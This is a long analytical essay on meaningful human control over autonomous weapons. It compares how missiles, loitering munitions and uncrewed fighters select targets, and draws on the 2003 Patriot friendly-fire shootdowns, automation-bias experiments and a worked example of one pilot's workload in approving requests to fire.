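Loitering munitions can give a soldier more control than the weapons they replace. A mortar crew can't stop a shell after firing it, even if a child walks into view, while a Switchblade operator can watch the target during the approach and call off the attack. Kelsey Atherton notes in Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* that the Switchblade adds video guidance to a job that mortars used to do. A camera and an abort button are a clear improvement over a mortar, provided the link holds and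 the operator notices a child in view, which nobody watching the video in Kabul did.

Bode and Watts respond that advertisements show calm operators at tidy screens, while soldiers near the front may be tired, under fire and inclined to trust what the software marks. Some manufacturers also want one person to handle several munitions. Poland's WB Group, for example, claims that one operator can control up to ten of its Warmates at once. An operator with the power to abort every attack might not have time to watch each one.

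The comparison with a mortar also assumes that the munition replaces a shell. Estimates of the Switchblade 300's price range from $6,000 to about $50,000, low enough for small infantry units to have their own precise airborne weapon. They may use it in a crowded street where a commander would have refused mortar fire. Control over each strike could then improve even as civilians face attacks that would not otherwise have happened. The catalogue has no figures on the strikes that munitions replaced or added, so it can't show whether this occurs.

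Another reply is that a weapon's capabilities do not prove how militaries use it. Horowitz has remarked that companies promoting a loitering munition's autonomy often mean its ability to adjust its flight and hit a target that a person has identified. This reply is a serious problem for Bode and Watts because their mechanism depends on repeated practice, while their catalogue mostly records design and marketing. Bode can answer that design is itself a practice, because engineers who build in target recognition have already made a choice about the operator's role. That answer does not cover training and combat, which outsiders can seldom observe.

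Some later loitering munitions also gave people more control than earlier ones. The Harpy, which picks its own target, came before the Harop and Switchblade, whose operators watch video. The camera lets them choose the target, as does the laser that Britain added to Brimstone. STM's denial suggests that people still strongly expect human approval, since a company would have little reason to drop the word "autonomous" if nobody minded. Bode and Watts themselves describe direct human control in real time as "a widely accepted principle".

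Their claim is therefore mainly about the quality of control. A person may still approve the attack, but with less time, less knowledge of the surroundings or less ability to question the software. SIPRI (2025) summarises the findings of AutoNorms, Bode's research project, fairly cautiously, as evidence that current practices could reduce people's role in decisions to use force. The evidence supports this cautious claim better than the stronger claim that control has fallen across all weapons. Testing the stronger claim would require records, for both old and new weapons, of how long operators had to decide, what they could see and how often they refused to approve an attack.

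Bode and Watts want states to act before such records exist. Bode et al. (2023) warn that without international rules, state practice will continue to set the level of human control. For loitering munitions, Bode and Watts propose requiring a person to assess each target directly and in real time, limiting the area and duration of an attack, and banning the use of machine learning in targeting. Applied to uncrewed fighters, these rules would allow an aircraft to wait while a pilot examines and approves each target, but would forbid an order to attack any enemy fighter in an area. They might also exclude the programs at Eglin that learned by trial and error when to take a shot, even though these request permission before firing.

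## Who selects the target: missile, reconnaissance drone and fighter compared

Some weapons find their targets only after launch. The three views of uncrewed fighters differ over whether the person who decided when and where to fire such a weapon selects the target, or the machine does. The answer depends on what "select" means, which the governments that use the word have never settled.

### Detecting and choosing

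Conn reports that Roff asked in 2016 whether "select", in the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, means detect or choose. If it means detect, every missile that locks on after launch selects its target, because its seeker has to detect something. If it means choose between alternatives, a missile selects a target when it finds two ships in its acquisition basket, but not when it finds only one.

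The Pentagon's 2012 directive defined target selection as the determination that a target or specific group of targets "is to be engaged". Gubrud (2015), a physicist writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, complained that this leaves out how the operator must specify the target, whether by name, type, location or behaviour. The 2023 revision partly addressed this by ruling out a general class of target, but a weapon may still pick individual targets from a specific group that an operator has selected.

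According to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Red Cross's 2015 definition gave "select" a much broader meaning: to search for or detect, identify and track a target. A missile that locks on after launch does all of this, and so does the Phalanx gun in automatic mode. Phalanx was therefore an autonomous weapon under that definition, but not under the one Britain used in 2018, when it argued that the gun only detects targets, using parameters its controller has set, and does not select them by its own reasoning.

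Read literally, the Pentagon and Red Cross definitions of autonomous weapons cover more existing weapons than many people assume, including a Brimstone in radar mode and a CAPTOR mine. The Pentagon narrows its definition with clauses on mines and homing missiles, which the Red Cross definition lacks. The Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series*, citing the Pentagon's law of war manual, describes even mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sari disagrees, because a mine typically reacts to whatever sets it off and does not compare possible targets.

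A broad definition of autonomous weapons need not lead to a broad ban. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that France and several other delegations wanted a wide description, with prohibitions in a separate part of the text. States that own homing missiles have still resisted such a description, partly because the weapons it covers could face restrictions later.

Another way to narrow the definition is to count only weapons with advanced software. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) focuses on autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. The United States has told the UN talks that such technical criteria could become obsolete, and that what matters is whether users can rely on a weapon to select and engage targets. The American approach is more useful for judging precedents,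 because a simple signal-matching program and a neural network can both determine which object a weapon attacks.

### Selection as a series of tasks

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argues that armed forces select a target in stages. Under NATO's procedures for planned attacks, political leaders first approve the kinds of target that staff may consider. Intelligence staff find candidates and build a file on each, and others check how reliable the information is. Each candidate then goes through a formal review of whether it is a lawful target. The commander approves a ranked list, and just before the attack the crew confirms that the object in front of them is the listed target. If a target appears unexpectedly, a single team may do most of this much faster.

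No weapon does all of these tasks, and Sari thinks it unrealistic to expect one to at present. Such a weapon would need something close to the computing power of an intelligence headquarters, access to the same information, and the ability to judge whether a source is credible. Even with the Harpy, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, compile the library of radar signals, and set how closely a signal must match before the munition attacks.

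Sari's main distinction is between a weapon sent against a target that people have already chosen and one sent to find members of a category. The first kind does not select a target, even if it uses a sensor to hit more accurately. A missile that locks on after launch is normally the first kind, because its operator expects it to find the intended target. But if the operator lets it attack any member of a category within a search area, it begins to resemble the second kind.

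In the UN talks, governments have also argued about whether a weapon must "identify" its target as well as select it. The expert group's chairman dropped the word from the draft in May 2025 and restored it that December. Sari finds at least five meanings in the debate, which for an attack on a warship would be:

- noticing that there is an object on the sea;
- confirming that it is the particular ship the crew chose;
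- matching it to a stored target profile;
- writing that profile before the mission;
- judging that the law permits an attack on it.

A seeker can do the first and third, and sometimes the second. People have to write the profile, at least in the systems Sari examines, and whether a machine may make the legal judgement is disputed. He recommends dropping "identify" again and using "select" for the whole process. States would then have to specify which tasks people do before launch and which the weapon does afterwards. This also closes a loophole, because if selection meant only the final approval, a weapon could be kept outside the definition by having a person approve everything it proposed.

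### Confirming a particular object

The last task in the series matters because the law of war requires an attacker to verify the actual person or object under attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari gives the example of an attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets but not whether a sensor has found a launcher or an ice-cream van. An officer can decide before launch that launchers are lawful targets, but cannot confirm the identity of an object that nobody has found yet. A weapon that chooses its own target must confirm the target's identity itself.

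This conflicts with the Red Cross position that people must make the legal judgements and so must assess every possible strike before activating the weapon. Sari objects that the Red Cross also wants target information checked up to the launch of an attack and, where feasible, during it. If the attack begins at activation, as the Red Cross maintains, only the machine is left to do the later checking.

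He does not conclude that such weapons are unlawful. He thinks a machine may verify a target if it can do so reliably enough, but commanders must use people where that is feasible and would give better results, other things being equal. For judgements the machine still cannot make, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive, he considers returning the decision to a person, which slows the attack, or programming the weapon to break off, which would make it much less useful near civilians.

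The Red Cross could answer that its proposed limits leave so little uncertainty that a commander can make the judgement in advance. This is reasonable for a weapon sent against warships in a small, otherwise empty stretch of sea, but less so for a fighter searching a large area.

How much verification is left to the machine also depends on what its sensor measures. The signal the Harpy detects is also what defines its targets. Sari compares it with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition whose maker, Rafael, advertises software that learns what a type of target looks like. In standard use, the operator assigns each munition a target. Sari imagines a similar weapon searching an area for air-defence vehicles and artillery by itself. It would have to classify vehicles by appearance, rank them, and track the chosen one until impact.

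An uncrewed fighter that chose its own targets would be closer to this imagined weapon than to the Harpy. An aircraft's shape, speed and radar reflection may suggest that it is an enemy fighter, but none of them proves that it is hostile. The software might also have to follow the same aircraft for a minute or more while others crossed its path. The Harpy is therefore a better precedent for attacking something that transmits a known signal than for recognising an enemy aircraft.

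### The seven stages compared

The table below shows whether people, machines or both carry out each of the seven stages of an attack. "Shared" means that both work on the stage during the mission. Setting a search area or writing a target profile beforehand does not count, because people would then have a share in nearly every cell. In the authorisation row, "before" and "after" mean that a person gives permission before or after the searching system finds its target.

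| Stage | Reconnaissance drone | Missile locked on before launch | Missile locked on after launch | Anti-radar loitering munition | CCA as described today | Fighter allowed to fire without a human order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Shared | Person | Shared | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Detection | Shared | Shared | Shared | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identification | Person | Person | Shared | Machine | Shared | Machine |
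| Choice of target | Person | Person | Shared | Machine | Shared | Machine |
| Authorisation | Person, after | Person, after | Person, before | Person, before | Person, after | Person, before |
| Guidance | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Detonation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

The drone is unarmed, so the last two stages in its column describe a missile fired from another aircraft. The missile that locks on before launch is an early Sidewinder, fired by a pilot who could normally see the target. The missile that locks on after launch is a long-range anti-ship missile. People find and choose a ship, and the missile's seeker then has to search for it again.

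Machines alone carry out four of the seven stages of an attack by today's CCA, compared with two for each kind of missile. But a person authorises the CCA's attack after its sensors have found the target, while the crew of a missile that locks on after launch must authorise the attack before the seeker finds anything. Counting automated stages would therefore make the CCA seem further from human control than this missile, even though it keeps a human check that the missile lacks.

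That check covers only the object on the operator's display. The CCA's missile may still have to find the target again after launch, as it might if a crewed fighter had fired it.

The CCA column is also the least certain, because it relies on officials' general descriptions. If a crewed aircraft supplied the target data, as in the Australian test, search and detection would be shared. If a pilot could order the CCA to attack anything hostile in an area, its column would match the last one. That change would affect only identification, choice and authorisation, and might need no new hardware.

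The loitering munition and the fighter that needs no order have identical columns. This supports the continuity view, because several states have owned the Harpy for decades and it already divides the stages this way. Someone who regards each firing as a separate attack would write "machine" in the authorisation row for both, but the columns would still match. Any case for treating the two weapons differently has to rely on something other than the seven stages.

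### What the stages do not measure

Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* that classifying weapons only by the degree of human involvement is too crude. He points to C-RAM, an American defence against rockets and shells, which can fit the Pentagon's semi-autonomous, supervised or autonomous category depending on its mode. He would also classify weapons by their purpose, what autonomy contributes to their functions and how engineers programmed them.

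Cox's categories mainly describe the equipment. Four other measures show how much a particular order leaves undecided: the area searched, the time since the last human decision, the breadth of the target profile, and whether anyone can recall the weapon.

The earlier missile had to search 113 square kilometres for a warship. Suppose an aircraft instead patrols for an hour at 200 metres a second, scanning a strip of sea 20 km wide. It travels 720 km and covers 720 × 20 = 14,400 square kilometres, about 127 times the missile's search area. It scans an area the size of the missile's in about 28 seconds.

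With the same traffic as before, one non-target ship per 100 square kilometres, the patrol would pass an average of 144 such ships, compared with 1.1 in the missile's basket. For the patrol to have a 95% chance of meeting none, traffic would have to fall to one non-target ship per 280,000 square kilometres, an area larger than the United Kingdom.

The aircraft can ignore ships that do not fit its target profile, so most of the 144 need not be in danger. Suppose its software mistakes one ordinary ship in 1,000 for an enemy warship, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one mistake is about 0.1% in the missile's area and 13% over the whole patrol. An error rate that looks excellent for a missile could therefore be unacceptable for a fighter.

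A reconnaissance drone flying the same patrol would pass the same 144 ships, but an analyst could look at its pictures and dismiss a fishing boat that the software had marked as a warship. Air forces can accept such a large search because people examine what the drone finds before anyone attacks it. The use of drones to search thousands of square kilometres is therefore not a precedent for letting an armed aircraft search such an area without human review of what it finds.

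| Weapon | Area searched | Time since the last human decision | Target profile | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile locked on before launch | Almost none | The missile's flight time | The object it is already following | Usually impossible |
| Anti-ship missile in the example | 113 sq km | 400 seconds | A ship's radar echo | Possible only with a data link |
| Harpy | Set by its crew | Up to nine hours | Known radar signals | Not in its original form, though it breaks off if the radar switches off |
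| CCA as described today | Possibly large, but a person reviews each target | From the order to fire until impact | The target the operator approved | Possible until it fires, if the link works |
| Patrol without a human order | 14,400 sq km | Up to an hour | Any enemy warship | Possible until it fires, if the link works |

Ships also move while the aircraft is in flight. A ship moving at 15 metres a second covers 54 km in an hour, so one that was well outside the strip at take-off could be in it when the aircraft arrives. Asking the commander to renew the order every ten minutes would reduce this risk without changing the aircraft, provided someone had up-to-date information about shipping.

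A narrower profile helps, but it has to be very narrow to offset such a large area. If one in ten of the other ships fits the profile, the patrol still meets about 14 possible false targets. To match the missile's 1.1, the profile would have to exclude all but one ship in 127. Recognizing a particular class of warship might achieve that in good conditions.

The fighter is easier to recall than most missiles, because its commander can call it back until it fires. But being able to fly home without attacking also makes longer searches practical.

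Unlike the seven stages, these measures separate the two columns. An order to search a few square kilometres for five minutes would put a fighter close to a homing missile, while an hour's patrol would put it much closer to the Harpy, or beyond it. The Harpy can search for longer than an hour, so the fighter is not worse on every measure. But the fighter has more difficulty recognising targets, because they may not transmit any distinctive signal.

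### The dispute over LRASM

Lockheed Martin's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is a difficult case for all these definitions. Gubrud describes a company video in which the missile avoids unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies one ship among several and plans its final approach. It does this without contact with a person, though it may communicate with other missiles. The video shows what the maker wanted to advertise, but does not establish how well the missile performs or how the navy uses it.

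In December 2013 Gubrud asked DARPA officials whether LRASM was an autonomous weapon, but they did not answer. He reports that John Markoff of the *New York Times* later got confirmation that the Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud disagreed because the missile finishes an attack without human help, which he considers enough to make it autonomous. He wrote that if the missile hits the ship the crew intended, this just means it hasn't malfunctioned yet.

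Gubrud judges the missile by what it does after launch, while the Pentagon judges it by what target the operator selected beforehand. Three invented orders show how much the Pentagon's judgment depends on how the weapon is used. The third column applies the chairman's explanation of September 2026, under which a weapon falls outside the UN description if people have determined a specific target or group.

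| Order to the missile | Pentagon's definition | UN experts' description | Gubrud's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack this cruiser, last seen here | Semi-autonomous, if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the cruiser is in the basket | Probably excluded | Autonomous |
| Attack the largest ship in this particular fleet | Semi-autonomous, if the procedures make it likely that only that fleet is in the basket | Probably excluded | Autonomous |
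| Attack any enemy warship in this area | Autonomous | Covered | Autonomous |

The second order is the hardest case because people have selected the fleet, but the missile selects the ship. Sari notes that when there are several possible targets, the law may require choosing the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. A missile programmed to find the largest ship would not necessarily choose that one. The missile is correctly labelled semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's rules, but the label obscures the fact that it selects which crew comes under attack.

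Scharre and Horowitz replied to Gubrud that the definition should focus on what the human decides. They proposed reserving the word "decision" for people, and pointed out that if all such missiles counted as autonomous, so would a German torpedo from the Second World War. Gubrud answered that machines make decisions in any ordinary engineering sense. Designers have to set how closely a ship must match the stored profile before the missile attacks. If they required complete certainty, the missile would never attack, so they have to accept some chance of hitting the wrong ship.

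Gubrud is right that the software does more than mechanically carry out a person's decision. But his test would also cover a Sidewinder that is already following one aircraft, since it needs no further help either. He accepts that many existing weapons would qualify and proposes exempting or restricting some by category, though he would ban LRASM. Anyone writing those exemptions would have to distinguish between following a chosen object and searching for a new one, and so would again face the question of selection that he meant his test to avoid.

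The classification matters in practice because the Pentagon exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no autonomous mode. The exemption is hard to justify for LRASM if crews can give it an order like the third one, but it is unclear from the video and the reported label whether they can. It is also hard to justify for an uncrewed fighter whose software can search for a class of target, even if pilots currently approve each aircraft it attacks.

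## Whether a human order to fire amounts to control

A pilot who approves every shot an uncrewed fighter takes has formally decided on each attack. The three views also differ over how much that decision matters. Work, who sees uncrewed fighters as continuing an accepted practice, thinks an attack must follow from a deliberate human decision but doesn't require approval at the last moment. Bode, who thinks earlier weapons had already weakened control, worries that people can approve every attack and still have little influence. Critics who object mainly to fighters that fire without an order still need to specify what kind of order would satisfy them.

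Requiring a human order means there is always an identifiable person who can answer for the attack afterwards, but it prevents a mistake only if that person would refuse a bad request to fire.

### What an order has to rest on

To refuse a request to fire for good reasons, a person needs:

- information about the target besides the software's conclusion, such as radar data or the target's recent movements;
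- enough time to look at that information and consider other explanations for it;
- the ability to refuse, which means that the aircraft holds its fire until it receives a yes, and that people under pressure do sometimes say no;
- knowledge of how the machine fails, including which harmless objects it mistakes for targets and how often.

An air force could measure whether its operators lower the share of attacks made on the wrong target by comparing how often they approve good and bad requests to fire. An operator who approves both at the same rate doesn't lower that share. Suppose the software sends 100 requests and ten of them concern the wrong target. If the operator approves 95% of the good requests and 90% of the bad ones, about 9.5% of the resulting attacks are mistakes, compared with 10% if every request were approved. If the operator approves only 20% of the bad requests, the share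 falls to about 2.3%.

Exercises with planted false targets could measure these rates. Accident inquiries can't, but they show which of the conditions were missing when requiring a human order failed to prevent a disaster.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, and in both cases people decided to fire.

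The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, reports that a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic identification signal and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

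| What an order needs | What the Patriot crew had |
|---|---|
| Information | The missile symbol, the missing reply and little knowledge of other traffic in the area |
| Time | About one minute |
| Ability to refuse | They could hold fire, but they had trained to engage early and thought they were under attack |
| Knowledge of failures | Training on generic threats, but not on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms |

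The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Tornado's crew didn't know that its identification equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had to radio its headquarters through a neighbouring battery.

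American investigators placed more emphasis on the aircraft's role. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed identification equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but considered those rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Refusing to fire could therefore have prevented the shootdown, but the crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

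On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the official summary, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which made the same mistake, as did a second battery seconds later. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command centre ordered two launches.

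The summary didn't explain why the operators mistook a jet for a missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* also reports a finding that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, again without details. That makes this accident harder to interpret than the loss of the Tornado, whose attackers had followed the rules.

The reports in the F/A-18 case reassured people more than they should have, because similar pieces of equipment can make the same mistake. The same could happen with uncrewed fighters. If four of them run identical software and all label an aircraft as hostile, the pilot may have no more evidence than if only one had.

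### Few missiles among thousands of aircraft

Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's design did not suit the war. The operating procedure was "largely automatic", and operators had learned to trust the software. This would have made sense under heavy missile attack, but Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

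Even a very accurate system can produce a large share of false alarms in those conditions. If, for example, the software recognised all nine missiles but mistook an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. A crew that knew this would have good reason to doubt a warning.

Patriot's record looks excellent per sortie but alarming per engagement. The two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 sorties, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put Patriot's rate of attacks on friendly forces at 18% of engagements, which the Army considered unacceptable. That figure matches two aircraft out of 11 engagements, if the other nine were the ballistic missiles. The rate per engagement is more useful to an operator deciding whether to fire, because it describes the situations in which that decision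 arises.

The Defense Science Board also noted that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. A missing reply was therefore weaker evidence of an enemy than it seemed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing which said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

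The board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. With only an extra approval button, the crews still would not have known that the warnings they received were often wrong. CNAS (2017), a study from a Washington think tank, likewise attributes the accidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

Mistakes of this kind still happen. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Both aviators ejected safely.

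The Patriot inquiries are good evidence that a trained crew can approve a mistaken attack while following its rules. They can't establish how often this happens, because correct refusals to fire don't lead to public inquiries. Another important difference is that the crew that shot down the Tornado believed waiting could kill them, whereas a pilot who refuses to let an uncrewed fighter shoot may lose only that aircraft, although the pilot's own fighter may be in danger too.

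### Accepting a machine's advice

Experiments can show how often people accept bad advice, because the researchers decide when the advice is wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Their experiment involved about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

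Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten harder rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation was right and whether the analyst or algorithm had finished testing and training.

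Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. That understates the adviser's influence, because the advice must often have matched what they already thought. If a random half of the recommendations were wrong, the adviser would have disagreed with the participant in about half of the rounds. If participants also rarely changed their answer when the adviser agreed with them, they changed it in roughly 46% of disagreements.

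People moderately familiar with AI relied on it most. Their predicted chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 29%, compared with 19% among the least familiar and 22% among the most familiar. Confidence in their own ability seemed to help people resist. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right and received an AI's advice. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested made surprisingly little difference, less than two percentage points on average.

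But changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing may do well to follow advice. People also followed a well-trained human analyst more often than a well-trained AI, so some of what looks like automation bias may be deference to anyone who seems competent.

The study suggests that a few seconds and an official-looking recommendation can change many people's judgement. It can't predict fighter pilots' error rate, because pilots train for years and face real consequences. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable substitute for military staff in such a simple identification task, but they recommend further research on people who do security work. They also measured general familiarity with AI, which is different from months of practice with one system and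 its faults.

### Supervising several weapons at once

The pilot of an uncrewed fighter may have to watch several aircraft as well as judge each target. The US Navy faced a related problem when it developed a new Tomahawk cruise missile. Earlier versions were fire-and-forget, but the new one could accept a different target in flight, so someone had to supervise it (Cummings, 2004). In a simulation that Cummings describes, the controller followed the missiles on a map and redirected them as the battle changed.

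Researchers tested 42 US Navy personnel on a two-screen simulation of this kind. They supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and sent some to urgent new targets while doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of what was happening. The researchers suggested that performance drops significantly once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. They compared the result with air traffic control, where controllers handling 17 aircraft do worse than those handling 10 or 11.

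Those numbers may not hold for a pilot with four uncrewed fighters, because the missiles flew themselves and the operators mainly had to decide which missile should go to which target. They didn't have to work out whether an approaching aircraft was an enemy, or fly an aircraft themselves. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* cites simulations in which one person controlled from one to 12 uncrewed aircraft, and notes that people who also fly by hand can control fewer. With such a wide range, we learn little from the number of aircraft unless we also know what the operator has to do for each one.

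Newer work has not settled whether a fighter pilot's order to fire amounts to control. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, argues that people can't directly control every aircraft in a large team. It proposes that they instead set the mission and its limits, deal with exceptions and authorise important actions. This would reduce the pilot's workload, but authorisation would be one of the few points where a person could catch a mistake.

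*FleetScape* (2026) describes a useful test of whether a supervisor understands the situation. Licensed and amateur drone pilots supervised a fleet through a mixed-reality display, and the researchers periodically froze the simulation to ask what the pilots had noticed, what it meant and what would happen next. An air force could do the same just after a pilot approves a shot. However, the results from drone pilots would not transfer directly to air combat. The F-22 flight of October 2026 involved only one uncrewed fighter and simulated tasks. The Eglin flights with two XQ-58s would be better evidence if the Air Force published what it learned about the pilots' workload.

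### Control before launch

The emphasis on the final order may be a mistake. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Merel Ekelhof examined how Western armed forces plan attacks. She read their doctrine, took part in targeting courses and war games, and spoke to more than 50 practitioners, including intelligence officers, commanders and legal advisers.

Ekelhof describes a six-phase targeting cycle, much like the NATO procedures that Sari sets out. Only the fifth phase involves firing. By then, lawyers have reviewed the targets, staff have matched weapons to them and estimated the harm to civilians, and the unit has received any restrictions on how it may attack. One intelligence specialist told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do 85% to 90% of targeting.

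A pilot could have little say at the last moment in an attack that many people had carefully controlled. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that a force could lawfully use weapons without direct human input in many situations if it followed steps similar to NATO's and people decided when and how to use each weapon. CNA (2018), a study by an American research organisation, draws on recent military operations to argue that human control over the "trigger pull" alone will not protect civilians adequately. It recommends safeguards throughout targeting, policy and testing.

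People also make serious errors when automation plays little part. The staff behind the Kabul strike watched the car for eight hours and still misunderstood what they saw. An extra approval by someone who shared their assumptions would probably have made no difference.

The Tornado inquiry largely supports this argument. Most of the factors it blamed arose before the battery detected the aircraft: the broad criteria, the missing codes, the weak communications, the crew's training and the choice of routes. Better decisions about any of them might have saved the Tornado without requiring more from the crew in that last minute. The Defense Science Board accordingly called for safe return corridors for aircraft as well as more operator control.

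Planning controls an attack only as far as the planners can foresee it. Ekelhof deals mainly with deliberate attacks on known targets and leaves out self-defence, because it allows much less planning. Air combat will often be closer to self-defence. Planners can decide where uncrewed fighters may go, which air routes they must avoid and what evidence is enough to call an aircraft hostile. They can't prepare a file on an aircraft that took off 20 minutes ago, so someone or something still has to judge whether that aircraft meets their criteria.

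Ekelhof reports that NATO countries ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in several campaigns, including Libya in 2011. She also warns that software such as Maven can influence planning long before any pilot receives a request.

Her research establishes that control can be spread among many people over weeks, and that most of it lies outside the decision to fire. Because the research describes procedures, it can't show how well those people catch errors. For an uncrewed fighter, planning and the final order also guard against different mistakes, as the earlier example of an airliner off its usual route showed.

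### One pilot and four uncrewed fighters

In an invented example with illustrative numbers, a pilot flies a crewed fighter and directs four uncrewed ones. Once a minute, each uncrewed fighter sends the pilot a request for permission to fire. The requests are evenly spaced, so one arrives every 15 seconds. Flying, watching for threats and using the radio take up 60% of the pilot's attention.

That leaves 40% of the pilot's attention for the requests, or 10% for each uncrewed fighter. A request arrives every 15 seconds, so each can get the equivalent of 15 × 0.4 = 6 seconds of full attention, a tenth of the minute that the Patriot crew had. Suppose a proper check of the target's movements, its identification reply and nearby air routes takes ten seconds of full attention. Each check then takes the pilot 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 seconds. In five minutes, the pilot can check 12 of the 20 requests, and eight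 go unchecked.

Even this assumes that the pilot can stay fully occupied without making more mistakes. The right-hand column below applies the 70% limit from the missile experiment, which may not be the right limit for pilots.

| Attention needed for flying and other work | Attention per request, using all the rest | Attention per request, keeping total work to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
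| 40% | 9 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| 60% | 6 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 80% | 3 seconds | None |

Only someone with no other work has time to spend ten seconds checking every request. An air force could give the approvals to a second crew member, or to an operator in another aircraft, as Australia did in its test with a crewed radar plane. It could also reduce the requests to at most one every 100 seconds, so that the pilot in this example could spend ten seconds checking each one and stay within the 70% limit.

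Another solution is to let the pilot approve an attack on a whole formation at once. If the four requests arriving each minute concerned one formation, the pilot could spend 24 seconds on a single decision. But if the software wrongly included a friendly aircraft in the formation, the same approval would authorize an attack on it.

The designers must also decide what happens to requests the pilot doesn't reach. If unanswered requests count as refused, the uncrewed fighters may miss their chance to fire or come under attack while they wait, which pressures the pilot to approve quickly. If the fighters can fire without an answer, the pilot can only veto attacks and is no longer in the loop. A pilot who spent one second on each request and approved them all could easily keep up, and the mission log would record 20 human orders to fire in five minutes.
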